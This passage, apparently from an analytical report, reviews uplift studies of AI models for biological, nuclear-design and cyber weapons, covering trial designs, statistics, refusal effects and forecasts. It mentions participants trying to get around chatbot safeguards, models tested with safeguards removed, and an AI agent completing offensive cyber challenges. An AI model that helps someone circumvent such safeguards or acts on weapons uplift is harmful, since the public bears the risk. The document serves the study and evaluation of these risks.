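Frank began his briefings by describing a common belief after the Second World War, that the atomic bomb had a secret which someone could pass to another country on a few pieces of paper. He said most technical people would think understanding was much harder to transfer. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, testified in 1945 that the "big secret" was that the thing had gone off. The physicists agreed that they had an advantage over the bomb's first designers because they knew a bomb was possible and had two more decades of published science to draw on.

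The result meant that the United States could not count on secrecy to stop a capable government from designing a weapon. Dobson and Selden presented it in the style of a television news programme to the CIA, the State Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and other bodies until the summer of 1968. The National Security Archive's account lists the audiences for these briefings but mentions no decision resulting from them. The public debate came much later. The Department of Energy released part of the summary report in 1995, and press articles made the experiment widely known in 2003, when many Americans feared nuclear terrorism.

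Selden told Stober that a terrorist group could certainly develop a nuclear weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. The experiment provides little support for this, because it dealt with a government's programme and left out the hardest stage. It also set the wrong goal for judging terrorists, because, as Wellerstein points out, they might settle for a much weaker explosion than the physicists were aiming for.

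People have also drawn opposite conclusions about secrecy from the experiment. Burr found it hard to fault the government for withholding design information while al-Qaeda was seeking a bomb. Wellerstein told Gizmodo that such heavy redaction felt "rather silly", since the experiment had shown that secrecy would not stop even a country with only three physicists. But secrecy may still delay a design it can't prevent. To measure the delay, Livermore would have needed a second team of similar physicists with access to the classified documents. If that team had finished a year earlier, secrecy would have added about a year to the design stage.

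Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) criticises the rule that made the physicists' ideas secret from the start. It notes that the government can also classify nuclear weapons information that private people produce on their own, as it last did in 2001, and calls the policy constitutionally questionable. The experiment gave the rule's defenders an argument, because it showed that outsiders can produce sensitive designs. But it also exposed a weakness of the rule, since physicists in other countries can read the same publications and American law doesn't bind them.

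### Few countries followed

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), so only five have joined the original four since the experiment began. Kennedy had spoken of 15 or 20 nuclear powers only as a possibility, but as a forecast the figure was too high, since the 1970s ended with about seven.

His pessimism was common. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed six decades of forecasts and found that most, especially those by independent experts, overestimated how quickly nuclear weapons would spread.

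This record is consistent with the verdict at Livermore, which concerned only the design. If anything, it fits the laboratory's decision to rank producing fissile material as the first problem. The National Security Archive still considers access to that material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Analysts also use a country's stock of it to estimate how many more weapons the country could build. SIPRI estimates that North Korea has assembled perhaps 60 warheads and has enough material for at least 30 more.

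But the difficulty of getting material doesn't fully explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons, because many that could have tried harder chose not to. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) attributes the small number to political barriers as well. Treaties made the bomb less acceptable, American promises of protection made allies feel less need for one, and governments that tried to build one risked sanctions. A forecaster who knew only that three physicists had designed a bomb could not have taken these choices into account.

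Yusuf found that foreign assistance was also a major factor in the long-term spread of nuclear weapons. The Livermore experiment modeled a country working alone from a library, whereas Libya got its documents and equipment from foreign suppliers.

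## Early AI uplift studies on knowledge and planning

The Livermore experiment tested a single team and had no control group. Since 2024, researchers studying AI and biological weapons have usually compared the answers or plans of a control group that had only the internet with those of people who also had an AI model. Participants in the studies described here don't make anything, so the studies cover only the knowledge and planning that a weapons project needs.

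Two of these studies appeared in January 2024. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested GPT-4. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), written for RAND, tested two unnamed chatbots. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials of the company's Claude models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, studied novices.

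| Study | Participants | Time allowed | Refusals by the model | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | One session of up to 5 hours | Students had the ordinary GPT-4; experts had a version that did not refuse | Experts who did not know who had used AI |
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 main teams of three | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours a person | Ordinary safeguards; one model refused often | Eight experts in biology or security |
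| Anthropic | Groups of 8–10 | Up to two days | Safeguards removed | Biodefence experts |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Ordinary safeguards | Mostly fixed correct answers |

The group sizes for Anthropic's trial come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

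### The results of 2024

OpenAI gave each participant five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The tasks concerned different agents, so that nobody could combine the answers into one weapon. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, which OpenAI noted might partly reflect the model's tendency to write long answers. Participants with GPT-4 did not finish faster or find the tasks easier. None of the differences was statistically significant.

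Under the scoring rule for accuracy, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps that depended on it. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The rule makes sense for a project in which every stage is necessary, but it can hide gains in knowledge.

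Each RAND team played attackers in one of four fictional scenarios and wrote a plan. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. Graders scored every plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), because a plan that fails on either count is not viable. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 would get 3 instead of the 5 that an ordinary average would give.

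Teams without AI averaged 3.52, and teams with AI averaged 3.30. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 64% of such experiments (p = 0.64). No plan scored high enough to count as satisfactory.

With only twelve teams, the RAND study had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The published team scores imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The result is therefore compatible with a gain almost as large as the one OpenAI measured among experts, though the two studies used different scales.

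Results from three extra teams suggested that the choice of people mattered more than access to AI. Two teams with little experience of biology or chatbots scored 2.12 and 1.25, although both had a chatbot. A team very experienced with chatbots had the highest score of all, 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its biological score mainly to diligent reading of published research. The team's score is also somewhat inflated because the graders did not discuss its plan together. Such discussions lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

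### How "not significant" became "no risk"

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the chatbots of summer 2023. They said they had not measured how far beyond, and urged people to keep watching newer models. But Walsh quotes them as concluding, when they released the report, that such models "do not increase the risk" of terrorists or other non-state groups attacking with biological weapons. He pointed out that this may overstate the results, since the experiment tested only planning.

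OpenAI summarized its result as "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4. *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024) mentioned the small gain in its headline. But the newsletter item *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* reported that the study had found GPT-4 "no more risky than online search", although participants with GPT-4 had scored higher on average in both groups.

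Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the study should worry people rather than comfort them. He mainly objected to its use of the Bonferroni correction, which demands stronger evidence for each comparison because a researcher who makes many comparisons will find some "significant" differences by luck. With 50 comparisons, for example (five measures, five tasks and two groups of people), the threshold for the p-value falls from 0.05 to 0.001. Marcus thought the correction was wrong here because the study had one obvious question, whether AI makes people more accurate. He also said that a study with only 25 people in each condition cannot prove that an effect is absent.

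OpenAI had already conceded much of this in its report. In a footnote, it said that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if the researchers had tested nothing else. It also acknowledged that with 100 participants, the study had low statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) and could find only very large effects. And it warned that the usual tests are designed to prevent false alarms, whereas a missed danger may do far more harm. RAND's Mouton, quoted by DailyAI, likewise said that the failure of current models did not mean future ones would fail.

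Marcus was right about the main question, but the footnote does not prove an effect, because a researcher who picks a test after seeing the results can pick one that comes out significant. The remedy is preregistration, or publishing the planned analysis before the results are known. Marcus called for a larger study with a single preregistered test.

Two of his other arguments were weaker. He compared the experts' gains on all five tasks to five coin tosses all coming up tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to be more skilled could have led on every one. He also noted that on one task four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold for concern, compared with one of the 25 without it. A random split of those five people would put at least four in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

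It is still unclear whether the chatbots of 2023 gave any real help with planning. The broader claim that language models do not increase the risk looks complacent, because later models did much better in similar tests. RAND also published the opposite judgement. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued from examples that existing models could already guide motivated users.

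### What refusals do to the result

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so an experiment with an ordinary model measures how much it can help with those safeguards in place. An experiment with a model that does not refuse comes closer to measuring the underlying ability. If the first experiment finds no gain, the model may lack the ability to help, or its safeguards may be working. The difference matters greatly if somebody later removes the safeguards or steals the model.

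RAND's study could not separate them. One of its chatbots refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to the internet, which would explain why they scored so close to the internet-only teams. The other answered more readily, but its users spent time checking its answers.

In OpenAI's study, the experts and students are hard to compare because only the experts had the version of the model that did not refuse. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts', and the students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. The experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students. Marcus inferred that experts were the people to worry about, but their larger gain may have come from their knowledge, their model or both.

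The better design depends on the decision it will inform. Whether a chatbot is safe for the public depends on what people can get from it with its safeguards on, so that decision calls for a test with safeguards, provided the participants try as hard as a real attacker would. To decide how strong the safeguards should be, one needs to know what the model could do without them. Even when a model never refuses, tests can understate its full ability. OpenAI's participants, for instance, used GPT-4 without web browsing or data-analysis tools.

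Zhang and colleagues reported that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards, and concluded that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a participant who mentions no difficulty may never have met a refusal. Many questions about biology have ordinary scientific uses. The figure shows that safeguards seldom got in the way of these tasks, but it doesn't measure how well they would stop someone who openly asked for help with an attack.

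### A result that led to a decision

In Anthropic's trials since 2025, participants have drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some using models with their safeguards removed. Anthropic reported that people with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical errors. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying that Opus 4 gave a "significantly greater" level of performance than Google search or earlier models.

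In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) explains that this level is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons such as pandemic germs. The protections include programs that check questions and answers for a narrow range of dangerous content, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

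Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company applied these measures to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Its policy requires them if a model reaches a set threshold of ability, or if the company has not shown that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had been able to rule out the need for them with its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not do so with Opus 4. It said it might later relax the protections.

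Anthropic's rule puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, so a small, inconclusive study would be a reason to add safeguards. Many readers of the 2024 studies found such a result reassuring because they assumed there was no danger until someone demonstrated an effect. Anthropic's rule is a better way to use weak evidence when a missed danger could be catastrophic and precautions do comparatively little harm, although safeguards sometimes block legitimate questions.

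In addition to the uplift trial, the Opus 4 system card (the test report Anthropic published with the model) describes two days of conversations between the model and an expert in bioengineering and biosecurity. The expert concluded that Opus 4 was unlikely to give specialists a seriously worrying amount of help. The new protections were therefore a response to doubts about what novices could do with the model, and Anthropic did not apply the even stricter level of protection it reserves for greater dangers.

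Anthropic presented its results as an important update to RAND's, and said models had improved substantially since 2023. They had, but RAND's teams also faced refusals and had seven weeks, while Anthropic's participants had a model without safeguards and at most two days. A short deadline may favour AI, because the control group has less time to find the same information without AI. Because of these differences, the two studies can't show how much of the change in results came from better models.

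Another problem is that Anthropic was testing its own product. Walsh had warned in 2024 that studies paid for by AI companies would raise suspicions of a conflict of interest, but also that outside researchers may not get access to unreleased or modified models. Anthropic paid the consulting firm Deloitte to do the grading, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it. Anthropic calls written plans an imperfect proxy for a real attack, which would also require materials, persistence and practical skill.

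Anthropic later extended its trials to specialists. In its 2026 system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that biologists with doctorates scored significantly higher with the model than with the internet alone. Even the best plans were not fully viable, which shows that a trial can find a significant gain well before anyone produces a workable plan.

### Ahead of the experts, behind the models

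Zhang and colleagues tested people on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring AI models) instead of asking them for open-ended plans. Ten participants had backgrounds in fields such as English or philosophy and answered many questions over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it. Comparing each person with themselves makes differences in ability matter less. Another 47, with scientific or technical training, mostly did one long computing task each, with or without AI. Those with AI could use several models and compare the answers.

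Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. This is a large gain, but novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

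On four of the eight benchmarks, the researchers could also compare the novices with experts who had the internet but no AI. The novices with AI did better on three. On a test of practical virology, for instance, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. The experts did better on molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. The experts' scores seem low because many questions required them to pick every correct statement in a list, with no credit for a partly correct answer. They also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the result does not show that novices with AI know more virology than experts do.

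On most of the benchmarks, the models did better alone than with a novice. In molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices using AI. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. About half of the novices with AI expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models, and a beginner has little basis for choosing between them. An uplift study can therefore underestimate what a more skilled user would get from the same models.

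Anthropic faced a similar problem when it scored Opus 4 on questions about unusual biology. The model averaged 0.45, but scored 0.81 when testers counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic relied on the average because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right. For the same reason, a model with a high benchmark score may help a novice less than the score suggests.

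The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that people add value on open-ended questions. But the result is a poor basis for a general conclusion, because the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early after a few participants found its questions online.

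Novices did no better with AI on one long virology task, scoring 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper they most needed. The result suggests that much of AI's benefit may lie in finding the right information. However, the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result hard to interpret.

The participants were also too sure of themselves. When people with AI said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for equally confident people without it. A would-be attacker this overconfident might waste months on a flawed plan, but might also attempt something he would otherwise have thought too difficult.

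Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge. Their results support only the claim about expertise, because their study had no hands-on tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial published the same month, found that LLM assistance did not significantly improve novices' completion of a whole workflow. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, concluded that the mental bottlenecks in dangerous biology are easing faster than the physical ones.

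### Cyber tasks

Researchers can test cyber skills more directly, because a participant can attack a practice computer without harming anyone. An early attempt by Meta, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), found no significant effect of AI for novices (p = 0.34) or experts (p = 0.75). The experts completed 6% fewer phases of an attack with AI than without it. But everyone tried one challenge with the internet alone and then a different one with AI, so practice, tiredness or a harder second challenge could have hidden a real effect or created a false one. Meta's researchers acknowledged that they could not draw a sound conclusion about AI's contribution.

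*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a 2026 experiment named after slang for unskilled hackers who rely on other people's programs, found a statistically significant gain. In 101 attempts by 38 novices, those who had code from AI models got 0.88 steps further through an attack on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). Counting steps let the researchers detect progress that a pass-or-fail score would miss, but an extra step does not necessarily bring an attack closer to succeeding.

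RAND's 157-participant trial for the UK AI Security Institute had a stronger design than Meta's because it compared separate groups. On the easiest of its three attack chains, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, though the difference was not significant. Refusals interfered here too. Aguirre and colleagues reported that half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up questions.

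RAND published these results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets an AI model act on a computer by itself. Two Claude models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. Human participants, who had eight hours and the chatbots of 2025, almost never completed the harder challenges.

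The follow-up had no human participants or control group, so it was not an uplift study. It showed that the trial's result, though sound for the chatbots tested, was already out of date when it appeared. A trial with people takes months to run and analyse, while a new model can attempt the same tasks in a day. The help had also changed from advice to agents that carry out the work themselves, so the user's lack of skill matters much less than it does with a chatbot.

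The practice computers had known weaknesses and nobody defending them. Sperisen and colleagues noted that AI may also be strengthening defenders, an effect these challenges cannot measure. They recommended that future tests include people who try to detect and stop the attack, though such tests would cost much more and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

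## The 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for novices

The early biology studies tested people on written work, but between June and August 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories, tested novices in a laboratory. It gave about half of the 153 participants access to AI models and counted how many in each group completed a set of practical tasks. The tasks were harmless, but together they represented work that someone making a biological weapon might have to do.

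### How the trial worked

Most of the participants were undergraduates from the Boston area, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They all took a four-hour course in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus AI and 76 to use the internet alone. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

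*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the novices in the trial worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with little guidance. Staff gave them safety training and told them the goal of each task, but not how to reach it. The novices also had to pick their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items.

The AI group could use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with their safety filters switched off, so refusals probably account for much less of the result here than in RAND's 2024 study. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the control group. Four people in that group later admitted to occasionally using AI to study, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

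Participants knew whether they had AI, but the staff who judged their work did not. Two coordinators collected samples under code names and mixed those from both groups before passing them on. The researchers registered the trial before participants began work, and registered a detailed analysis plan before learning who had been in which group. They made some changes, such as lowering the standard for one task and choosing a statistical test better suited to small numbers, but they did not yet know the groups, so they could hardly have picked changes to favour one side.

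The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The researchers consulted their funders about the design but gave them no authority over it. The board also included Kathleen Vogel, one of the scholars who had argued that assessments of biological weapons neglect practical skill.

### Four people against five

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

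The difference is −1.4 percentage points. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

−1.4 ± 1.96 × √(5.2 × 94.8 / 77 + 6.6 × 93.4 / 76) ≈ −1.4 ± 7.5,

or roughly −9 to +6 points. A formula better suited to such small counts gives about −10 to +7.

The result is good evidence against a large effect. When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, a gain of almost 22 percentage points. The result is incompatible with a gain of even half that size. The AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

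But a smaller effect could still matter. An increase from 6.6% to 12% lies within the interval and would nearly double the success rate. The researchers calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which is about the same increase. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If many people attempted a dangerous project, a tool that doubled a small chance of success would double the expected number of successes.

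The trial was imprecise because so few people completed the tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough if the planners' assumptions had been right, but the tasks were much harder than the planners expected. With one more success, the AI group would have matched the control group, and with two more it would have been ahead.

### Signs of help on single tasks

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The table calls the three core tasks A, B and C.

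| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Core task A | 69% | 55% |
| Core task B | 16% | 18% |
| Core task C | 18% | 12% |
| Additional task | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The largest difference was on task A, where it just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). People with AI also passed this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded at task A with AI and 63% without it, a significant difference (P = 0.025). However, this comparison leaves out people who gave up, and they may have done so because the work was going badly, so the comparison of everyone who started is more reliable.

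The AI group did better on two of the three core tasks, but only four of its members completed all three, compared with five in the control group. That difference is too small to need an explanation. Nobody could attempt task C without passing task A, so anyone who passed B and C had completed all three. If success at B were unrelated to success at C, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the control group would have passed both. The actual figures were higher in both groups, which suggests that the same able people tended to pass both tasks.

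The researchers also split the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead at 21. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people had to pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, even if it did not help them finish.

The researchers combined this evidence in a statistical model that estimates each participant's general skill, the difficulty of each task and the effect of AI on each task. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so results on the easier tasks, where more people succeeded, also inform the estimates for the harder ones. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true value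 lies in that range. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%.

For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate was 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The model in effect attributes part of the AI group's poor overall result to chance, because the group did better elsewhere. That is reasonable if AI helps with hard tasks about as much as with easy ones. But if AI helps with the easy tasks and not with the bottleneck, the model's estimate is too high for the whole project. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so the result is a good reason to run another trial but does not confirm that AI helped.

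### How the novices used AI

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded a picture. Those who used AI more did no better on task A. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

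This may be because the models were poor at teaching practical work, because the novices were poor at getting help from them, or both. In an essay published by METR, one of the trial's researchers noted that such a trial measures the combined effect of a model's ability and the participants' ability to use it.

An earlier, smaller study had similar problems. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in New Mexico, with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed a three-day task, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance alone would put at least three of the four successful people in the AI group about 26% of the time.

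The pilot's results after two attempts are unclear. The paper reports that four of five participants succeeded with AI and three of five without it, but it also states that only one more person in the control group succeeded on the second attempt, which would bring that group's total to two. Staff helped participants who got stuck, so even a correct count would not show what novices can do alone.

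The staff's observations were the more useful part of the pilot. Early sessions used a version of ChatGPT that could take video and speech, but most people found it distracting and went back to text. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The later model used in the pilot proper seemed not to have this problem, though some participants found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work.

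### What the forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its result. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median forecasts for the share of each trial group that would complete all three core tasks.

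| | Internet only | With AI | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The median forecast for the AI group was about five times the actual figure. The forecasts were too high, since even the superforecasters' implied gain of 8 points lies just outside the trial's interval.

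The superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and the virologists' the least, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The virologists mainly misjudged how well novices would do without AI. They expected AI to make success 1.3 times as likely, which matched the researchers' statistical model, while the superforecasters expected AI to make it twice as likely. Specialists who perform such tasks every week may have forgotten how hard they found them at first.

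The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Parry and colleagues counted an outbreak as very large if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. After learning the trial's result, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six of them lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

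This modest response was sensible because the trial tested only one part of one route to an outbreak, and the estimate also covered laboratory accidents unrelated to novices. The forecasters raised their median estimate to 0.7% when asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They thought a fivefold increase in novices' success would roughly double the risk of an outbreak.

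### What the notebooks showed

The trial's low success rates seemed to support the view that practical skill was the real obstacle. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND challenged this reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), after reviewing the AI group's laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

They concentrated on core task B, the only task on which the AI group did worse. It began with a planning choice that participants could make entirely at a computer, so AI should have been especially useful for that step. In the original data, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 of those chose the right ones, but only 12 people completed the task. On these figures, 44 people planned correctly and then failed at the practical work.

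But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. Although this was a sensible way to hedge, it meant that someone could request the right option without choosing it in the end. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked what each person used in their final attempt.

| Stage of core task B | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
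| Made the right choice | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | Not checked | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

The reanalysis reclassifies 27 people from one kind of failure to another. Of the 48 who requested materials but did not complete the task, 31 had an unworkable plan in their final attempt, and the other 17 failed with a workable one. This was partly because the models often gave wrong advice. The trial's paper had reported frequent model errors on this task, but its coding obscured how many participants had gone wrong as a result.

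So the low success rate on task B does not show that hands-on skill was the only barrier, or even the main one. A better model might have given many more people a workable plan. But hands-on skill did matter, since 17 of the 29 people who had a workable plan failed.

The 41% is an upper estimate of how well the whole group would have done with the right plan. The 29 people who planned correctly were probably more careful or able than the others, and so more likely to succeed at the practical work. Some of the others may have started with a workable plan, failed in the laboratory and switched to an unworkable one. The reanalysis covers only final attempts, so it would count these people as planning failures. If none of the 31 people with unworkable plans could have done the practical work, the true rate among those who requested materials would be 12 in 60, or 20%.

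At these two rates, roughly 12 to 25 people would have completed task B if the models had given all 60 a workable plan. That is 16% to 32% of the AI group, compared with the actual 16%. Better advice might therefore have made no difference to the success rate on this task, or as much as doubled it. The effect on all three core tasks would have been smaller if people then failed at A or C.

The counts cover only people who had AI. They help explain why those people failed, but a similar count for the control group would be needed to show how much the models helped or hurt compared with the internet.

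### Is practical skill a barrier?

The trial revived the older dispute about tacit knowledge, and the sceptics who had studied state weapons programmes could point to several of its results. Nearly all the novices failed to complete the core tasks, even though they had a stocked laboratory, about 156 hours and models that beat experts on written tests. They preferred videos of people doing the work to written advice. The Los Alamos researchers also thought that an untrained person's main barrier is often skill rather than knowledge.

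In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that relying on this barrier is dangerous. They say people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Learning to follow a longer procedure reliably, or to recognise common mistakes, takes weeks to months. Only the ability to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years, and they think much of the academic literature is about this kind of expert judgement.

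They add that basic laboratory skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and thousands of students, some still at school, enter an annual biology competition. If a simple form of misuse requires only basic skills, inexperience protects the public for a few weeks or months at most.

The trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the control group passed task A without a teacher or AI. The trial's paper presents this as surprising because people had thought such skills depended on a mentor, although the researchers had assumed a rate of 53% when planning the study. Tasks B and C fit the argument less well, since the pass rate for each was below one in five in both groups. The number of degrees shows that many people can learn these skills in a course, but not that they can learn them alone in a few weeks, because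 university students also have teachers and years of practice.

Jia and colleagues' argument mostly concerns the danger that exists without AI. If basic skills are easy to acquire, more people could attempt a weapon than the sceptics think, but AI can help less at that stage. The number of people with biology degrees also suggests that lack of intent, rather than lack of skill, already prevents many attacks.

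The trial cannot settle the sceptics' broader claim, which was about organisations that must combine many people's skills over several years. Active Site tested individuals on separate tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials. This made the participants' job easier than a real attacker's, although it was harder in other ways because they had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help, even on an internet forum.

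Another disagreement is about whether AI can supply tacit knowledge itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it can supply some kinds, and that models can now help with troubleshooting through live video and audio. The two laboratory studies offer less support for this view. The Los Alamos volunteers disliked video and speech, and in the larger trial people who uploaded more pictures did no better on task A, though these were beginners using early tools.

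*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, calls the laboratory evidence mixed. It suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The 2025 trial found no sign that earlier experience changed AI's effect on task A, but 84% of its participants were near the bottom of the scale for experience, so it had little ability to detect such a difference.

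### No published trial with 2026 models

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the models it tested are now well behind the best. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions much better. The researchers expect that a new trial could find a larger effect. But their evidence concerns the quality of the advice, and a trial would also have to show that novices can act on it.

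No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. The nearest evidence comes from AI companies' tests on paper. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes expert assessments and a planning exercise. As a precaution, the company treats these models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It also found that users who knew how to challenge the models caught more of their errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. The novices in the 2025 trial had the same difficulty.

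The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by Reflection, another AI company, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gave novices material help. That conclusion is too strong for a small sample with one extreme result. The trial also compared two AI models, so it does not show how much either helps beyond what novices could do with the internet alone. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

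Repeating the 2025 trial need not be very expensive by the standards of AI companies. The original cost $1.9 million, according to METR, but it also took four people more than a year of work. The trial measured the success rate of novices without AI, which experts had previously only guessed at.

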